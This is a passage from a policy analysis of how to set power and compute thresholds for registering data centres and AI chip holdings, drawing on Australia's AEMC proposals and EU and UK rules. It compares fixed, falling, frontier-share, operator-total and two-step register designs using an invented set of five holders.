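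Some of the AEMC's own evidence seems to count against the higher figure. The market operator, which runs the grid, modelled how a fault in New South Wales would affect only loads below 40 MW. It found that by 2029–30, enough of them would disconnect at once to match or exceed the loss of one large industrial plant. In the best-known real incident, in July 2024, 60 data centres in Virginia took 1,500 MW of demand off the grid during a single fault, as AEMC (2026) reports in its announcement of the draft. That is 25 MW each on average, so many of them may have been below the proposed threshold. The AEMC relies on network companies' discretion to deal with smaller sites. This could work if the companies use it, but inconsistent discretion was one of the problems the AEMC set out to fix.

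The AEMC may not keep the 30 MW figure. After objections to the draft, it held a working group in July on ways to refine the tiers and postponed its final decision to 29 October 2026. Other Australian governments have adopted the same figure. Victoria plans to make electricity distributors alert the energy minister before they connect any project above 30 MW, according to The Straits Times' *Australian energy officials warned of data centre risk*. Placing the duty on distributors is a good idea for any register, because a data centre can't connect to the grid without telling them.

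The 30 MW proposal shows the risk of basing AI oversight on a threshold written for another purpose. Suppose Australia had an AI register that covered every "large" inverter-based load. If the rating includes cooling, a site just under the old threshold has room for about 2,800 H100s at a PUE of 1.3, and a site just under the new one has room for about 16,600. The amount of compute a site could hold without reporting would have grown sixfold because of a decision about voltage dips. A register that uses an existing definition should therefore copy the number into its own rules, so that changes to the original don't affect it.

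The computing capacity of a megawatt also grows while the standards are being updated. In December 2023, the market operator finished the review that led to these changes, and the decision was planned for almost three years later. At the working growth rate of 1.3 times a year for computing per watt, a megawatt's capacity roughly doubles in that time. The operator has to review the standards only once every five years, and over five years that capacity would grow nearly fourfold.

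### A power threshold that holds computing constant

A formula in the law could adjust a power threshold every year without a new decision:

threshold after *t* years = starting threshold ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)^*t*

The efficiency gain is the factor by which FLOP/s per watt grows each year. If it is 1.25, a threshold that starts at 1 MW becomes

1 MW ÷ 1.25^4 = 1 MW ÷ 2.44 ≈ 0.41 MW

after four years. A site with 0.41 MW of the newest chips then has the same computing capacity as a 1 MW site had at the start.

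| Yearly efficiency gain | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 0.64 MW | 0.41 MW | 0.26 MW | 0.11 MW |
| 1.30 times | 0.59 MW | 0.35 MW | 0.21 MW | 0.07 MW |
| 1.43 times | 0.49 MW | 0.24 MW | 0.12 MW | 0.03 MW |

Lawmakers would have to pick an annual growth factor in advance, and they could be wrong. If they chose 1.25 and the true figure was 1.43, a site at the threshold would hold 1.7 times the intended computing after four years. If they chose 1.43 and the true figure was 1.25, it would hold a little under 0.6 times the intended amount. Both errors are smaller than the error from leaving the threshold at 1 MW, where the computing at a site of that size would grow to between 2.4 and 4.2 times its original level.

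The regulator could avoid the forecast by using the chips actually on sale:

threshold = computing capacity to hold constant ÷ FLOP/s per megawatt of the most efficient hardware

If a threshold that started at 1 MW of H100s were updated to match current hardware, it would now be 0.43 MW, the power at which Vera Rubin racks match the H100s' 16-bit speed. A threshold updated this way changes in steps as new hardware comes out, and officials would have to specify a number format and publish their calculation. It is the better choice for a regulator with a few technical staff. A threshold that changes at a fixed rate suits a legislature that doesn't trust officials to keep the figure up to date.

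Neither version accounts for better algorithms. Keeping the threshold at the same level of computing capability would mean lowering it from 1 MW to about 0.15 MW in four years, even at the slowest combined rate given earlier, 1.6 times a year. The threshold would have to fall more than twice as far, based on estimates that researchers still dispute.

The main drawback of a falling threshold is that it would require reports from operators with no AI hardware. A bank whose server room has drawn 450 kW since 2015 would eventually have to start reporting even though it had changed nothing. Few UK sites would be affected at present, since only about 22 known sites are between 0.5 and 1 MW. The EU has many more. If its 500 kW threshold were divided by 1.3 each year, it would reach 104 kW after six years. A threshold of about that size would cover some 16,000 enterprise data centres, based on figures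 from the Commission's consultants. If each form took one day, operators would spend more than 70 working years annually on the forms, most of which would report no accelerators.

A one-line declaration would remove most of this burden. An operator whose facility falls between the original threshold and the current one could state that it has no accelerators, and file nothing more until that changes. Small operators would still need to know about the rule to comply, and some wouldn't know about it.

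A falling threshold also eventually becomes too low to be useful. If a 1 MW threshold is divided by 1.3 every year, it reaches about 70 kW after ten years, which is less than half the power of one Vera Rubin rack. Any site with at least one such rack would then be above the threshold, and asking operators how many chips they have would be simpler than asking about their power.

### Frontier shares, operator totals and two steps

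A regulator that wants to watch only the leading companies could set the threshold as a share of the largest clusters' capacity. The largest sites in 2026 have roughly a million H100-equivalents, so a 1% threshold would be about 10,000. The list of operators above the threshold would stay short even as the world's total computing capacity grew.

If the threshold were tied to the largest cluster, the amount of compute that other companies could hold without reporting would grow as that cluster did. At 2.5 times a year, the growth that Pilz and colleagues measured in leading AI supercomputers, the threshold would be about 390,000 H100-equivalents after four years. That is nearly as much as Meta's Prometheus site had in January 2026. One company could also change every other company's reporting duties by opening a campus, and the regulator may know little about that campus if it is abroad. Using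 the average of the ten largest clusters would make the threshold steadier, but it would still rise.

Regulators can identify a company that spreads its computing over many small rented halls if the law adds up the equipment each company runs across all its sites, rather than the buildings. Under such a law, a colocation company that owns no servers has nothing to report.

A single rule can also combine measures of power and computing. Singapore's new law, as The Straits Times describes it, joins its capacity and revenue tests with "or". Australia's planned national standards are similar. They would cover data centres of 30 MW or more and, separately, any company that carries out large-scale AI training in the country, according to International Business Times Australia's *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). Rules that join tests with "or" are hard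 to avoid but cover many irrelevant operators. Rules that use "and" cover fewer operators, but an operator can avoid them by staying below one of the thresholds, as a company could have done with the link speed in the US order.

Applying the tests in sequence avoids some of this trade-off. In a two-step design, a low threshold for power triggers registration on a short form, which lists the holder's name, its sites, their power and the number of accelerators by model. A computing threshold then triggers a detailed report on networks, planned expansion and major customers. The holder of an old business site that meets only the power threshold files just the short form.

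The two numbers have to fit together. Someone with very efficient chips could pass the computing threshold while still below the power threshold, and the regulator would have no record of them. To prevent this,

registration threshold < computing threshold ÷ FLOP/s per megawatt of the most efficient hardware

Suppose the computing threshold is 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 300 H100s. Vera Rubin racks reach it at about 0.19 MW, so a registration threshold of 0.1 MW is low enough. If computing per watt grew 1.3 times a year, 0.1 MW would stay low enough for a little over two years, after which the power threshold would have to fall. The law should also require any holder who passes the computing threshold to report, even if the regulator is late in lowering the power threshold.

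### Five holders under five designs

An invented set of five holders shows how the designs differ.

| Holder | IT load | Equipment | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business site | 3 MW | Old servers without accelerators | None |
| AI hall | 0.45 MW | Three new GB200 racks | 550 |
| Colocation site | 2 MW | Forty tenants with 50 kW each, one of them with H100 servers | 32 |
| Developer | 4 MW | H100 servers in ten rented halls of 0.4 MW | 2,900 |
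| Campus | 200 MW | GB200 racks | 240,000 |

Each of the developer's halls is a separate building with its own landlord, and the landlords have no other sites. The companies behind the business site, the AI hall and the campus run both the building and the equipment. No design here has a higher threshold for enterprise sites.

The fixed design sets the threshold at 1 MW per site. The falling design divides that threshold by 1.25 each year, which gives 0.41 MW after four years. The frontier-share design uses 10,000 H100-equivalents at one site, and the operator-total design uses 1 MW of equipment across all of a company's sites. In the two-step design, operators register if the buildings or equipment they run have a total IT load of at least 0.1 MW, and they file a detailed report if they have at least 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s in total.

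| Design | Who reports | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed site threshold | Business site, colocation site, campus | Three addresses and 205 MW, but not where the AI chips are |
| Falling site threshold | The same three and the AI hall | A fourth address, again without its chips |
| Frontier share | Campus | The capacity of the largest holder |
| Operator total | Business site, developer, campus | All ten of the developer's halls under one name, but no chip counts |
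| Two steps | All five and the ten landlords register; the AI hall, developer and campus file detailed reports | Who holds more than about 300 H100-equivalents, where, and which chips |

The EU's 500 kW threshold would give the same result as the fixed 1 MW threshold, because the AI hall and the developer's halls are below both. Two of the three sites listed under it would have almost no AI computing.

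Every design covers the campus, which has almost 99% of the computing power in this set, so a government that only wants the approximate national total could use any of them. Only some designs cover the developer, whose 2,900 H100s could train a model well past the EU AI Act's compute threshold within a year.

Each of the developer's ten halls is 10 kW below the falling site threshold, so none of them is covered. If lawmakers had assumed growth of 1.3 times a year, the threshold would be 0.35 MW and all ten halls would be above it. But the ten landlords would file the reports, which might still not name the developer.

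Combining the falling threshold with the operator total works better. If every company with at least 0.41 MW of equipment across its sites had to report, the AI hall, the developer, the campus and the business site would file four forms in total. If the form included a question about accelerators, the regulator would learn nearly as much as from the two-step design, which requires 15 registrations to find the same three AI holders.

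The extra registrations are still useful as a check on developers. Under an operator total, the regulator depends on the developer to report itself. Under the two-step design, ten landlords also register their halls. If the form asks them to name large tenants, the same company appears ten times, and the regulator can easily spot a developer that hasn't reported. For a country with a few hundred data centres, this check adds little work, and the two-step design is better. Across the EU, which has thousands of small enterprise sites, a falling operator total seems a more realistic start.

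### Legal certainty, cost, security and stale figures

A moving threshold makes it harder for operators who plan a building years ahead to know which rules will apply when it opens. The AEMC accepts this in part, since its draft includes transitional arrangements for projects that are already negotiating a connection. A threshold that stays fixed for years can also create uncertainty, as happened in Australia, where each network company applied the old 5 MW figure differently. A published formula is more predictable than a fixed number applied inconsistently or a minister's discretion. If the regulator announced each year's threshold twelve months in advance, an operator could look up whether it would have to report. A threshold based on a frontier share is less predictable over a longer period, because it depends on what other companies build.

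Existing sites do not need an exemption from a register when the threshold changes. An exemption makes sense for technical standards because replacing a power system is expensive, but filling in a form takes the same work at an existing site as at a new one.

The AEMC rejected compulsory registration in March, arguing that making every large inverter-based load register with the market operator would impose substantial burdens whatever the site's effect on the grid. By July it had changed its position on data centres. PV Tech reports that the AEMC's advice to energy ministers included registering them as market participants, so that the operator could see these loads in real time and enforce new obligations to back up their renewable power. The advice is preliminary, and the AEMC expects the registration and connection reforms to take 24 to 36 months after ministers endorse them.

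Registering as a market participant is much more burdensome than filing a short form about chips, so the March objection applies only partly to chip reporting. The draft rule contains a lighter alternative, which would extend the operator's list of technical performance standards to sites that aren't registered participants. Officials would then see those standards without requiring every site to register. An AI register could similarly keep the first step short and reserve the more burdensome questions for holders above the computing threshold.

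Data security is harder to ensure with the designs that work best. A thief would learn very little from ten landlords' entries for 0.4 MW halls, while the developer's own return would list every location and chip in one document. The regulator can reduce the risk by storing detailed reports separately from the basic list and limiting who can open them. It also needs clear law on publication. EUDCA points out that the EU directive requires operators to publish some individual information, including the names of the owner and operator, which contradicts the confidentiality rule in the Commission's regulation. Secure storage can't protect information that another law requires operators to publish, so lawmakers should resolve the conflict before anyone submits a chip count.

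Annual reports also go out of date, and on the EU's schedule the data can be up to sixteen months old. Requiring everyone to report more often would solve this but create a lot of work. It would take less work to require an update only after a significant change, as the UK scheme would for the details that operators give Ofcom. In a two-step register, the obvious trigger is crossing the computing threshold, with perhaps 30 days to report it. Operators already above the threshold could report again when their capacity grew by a quarter. The operator of an old business site, which changes little from year to year, would only have to confirm its entry annually.
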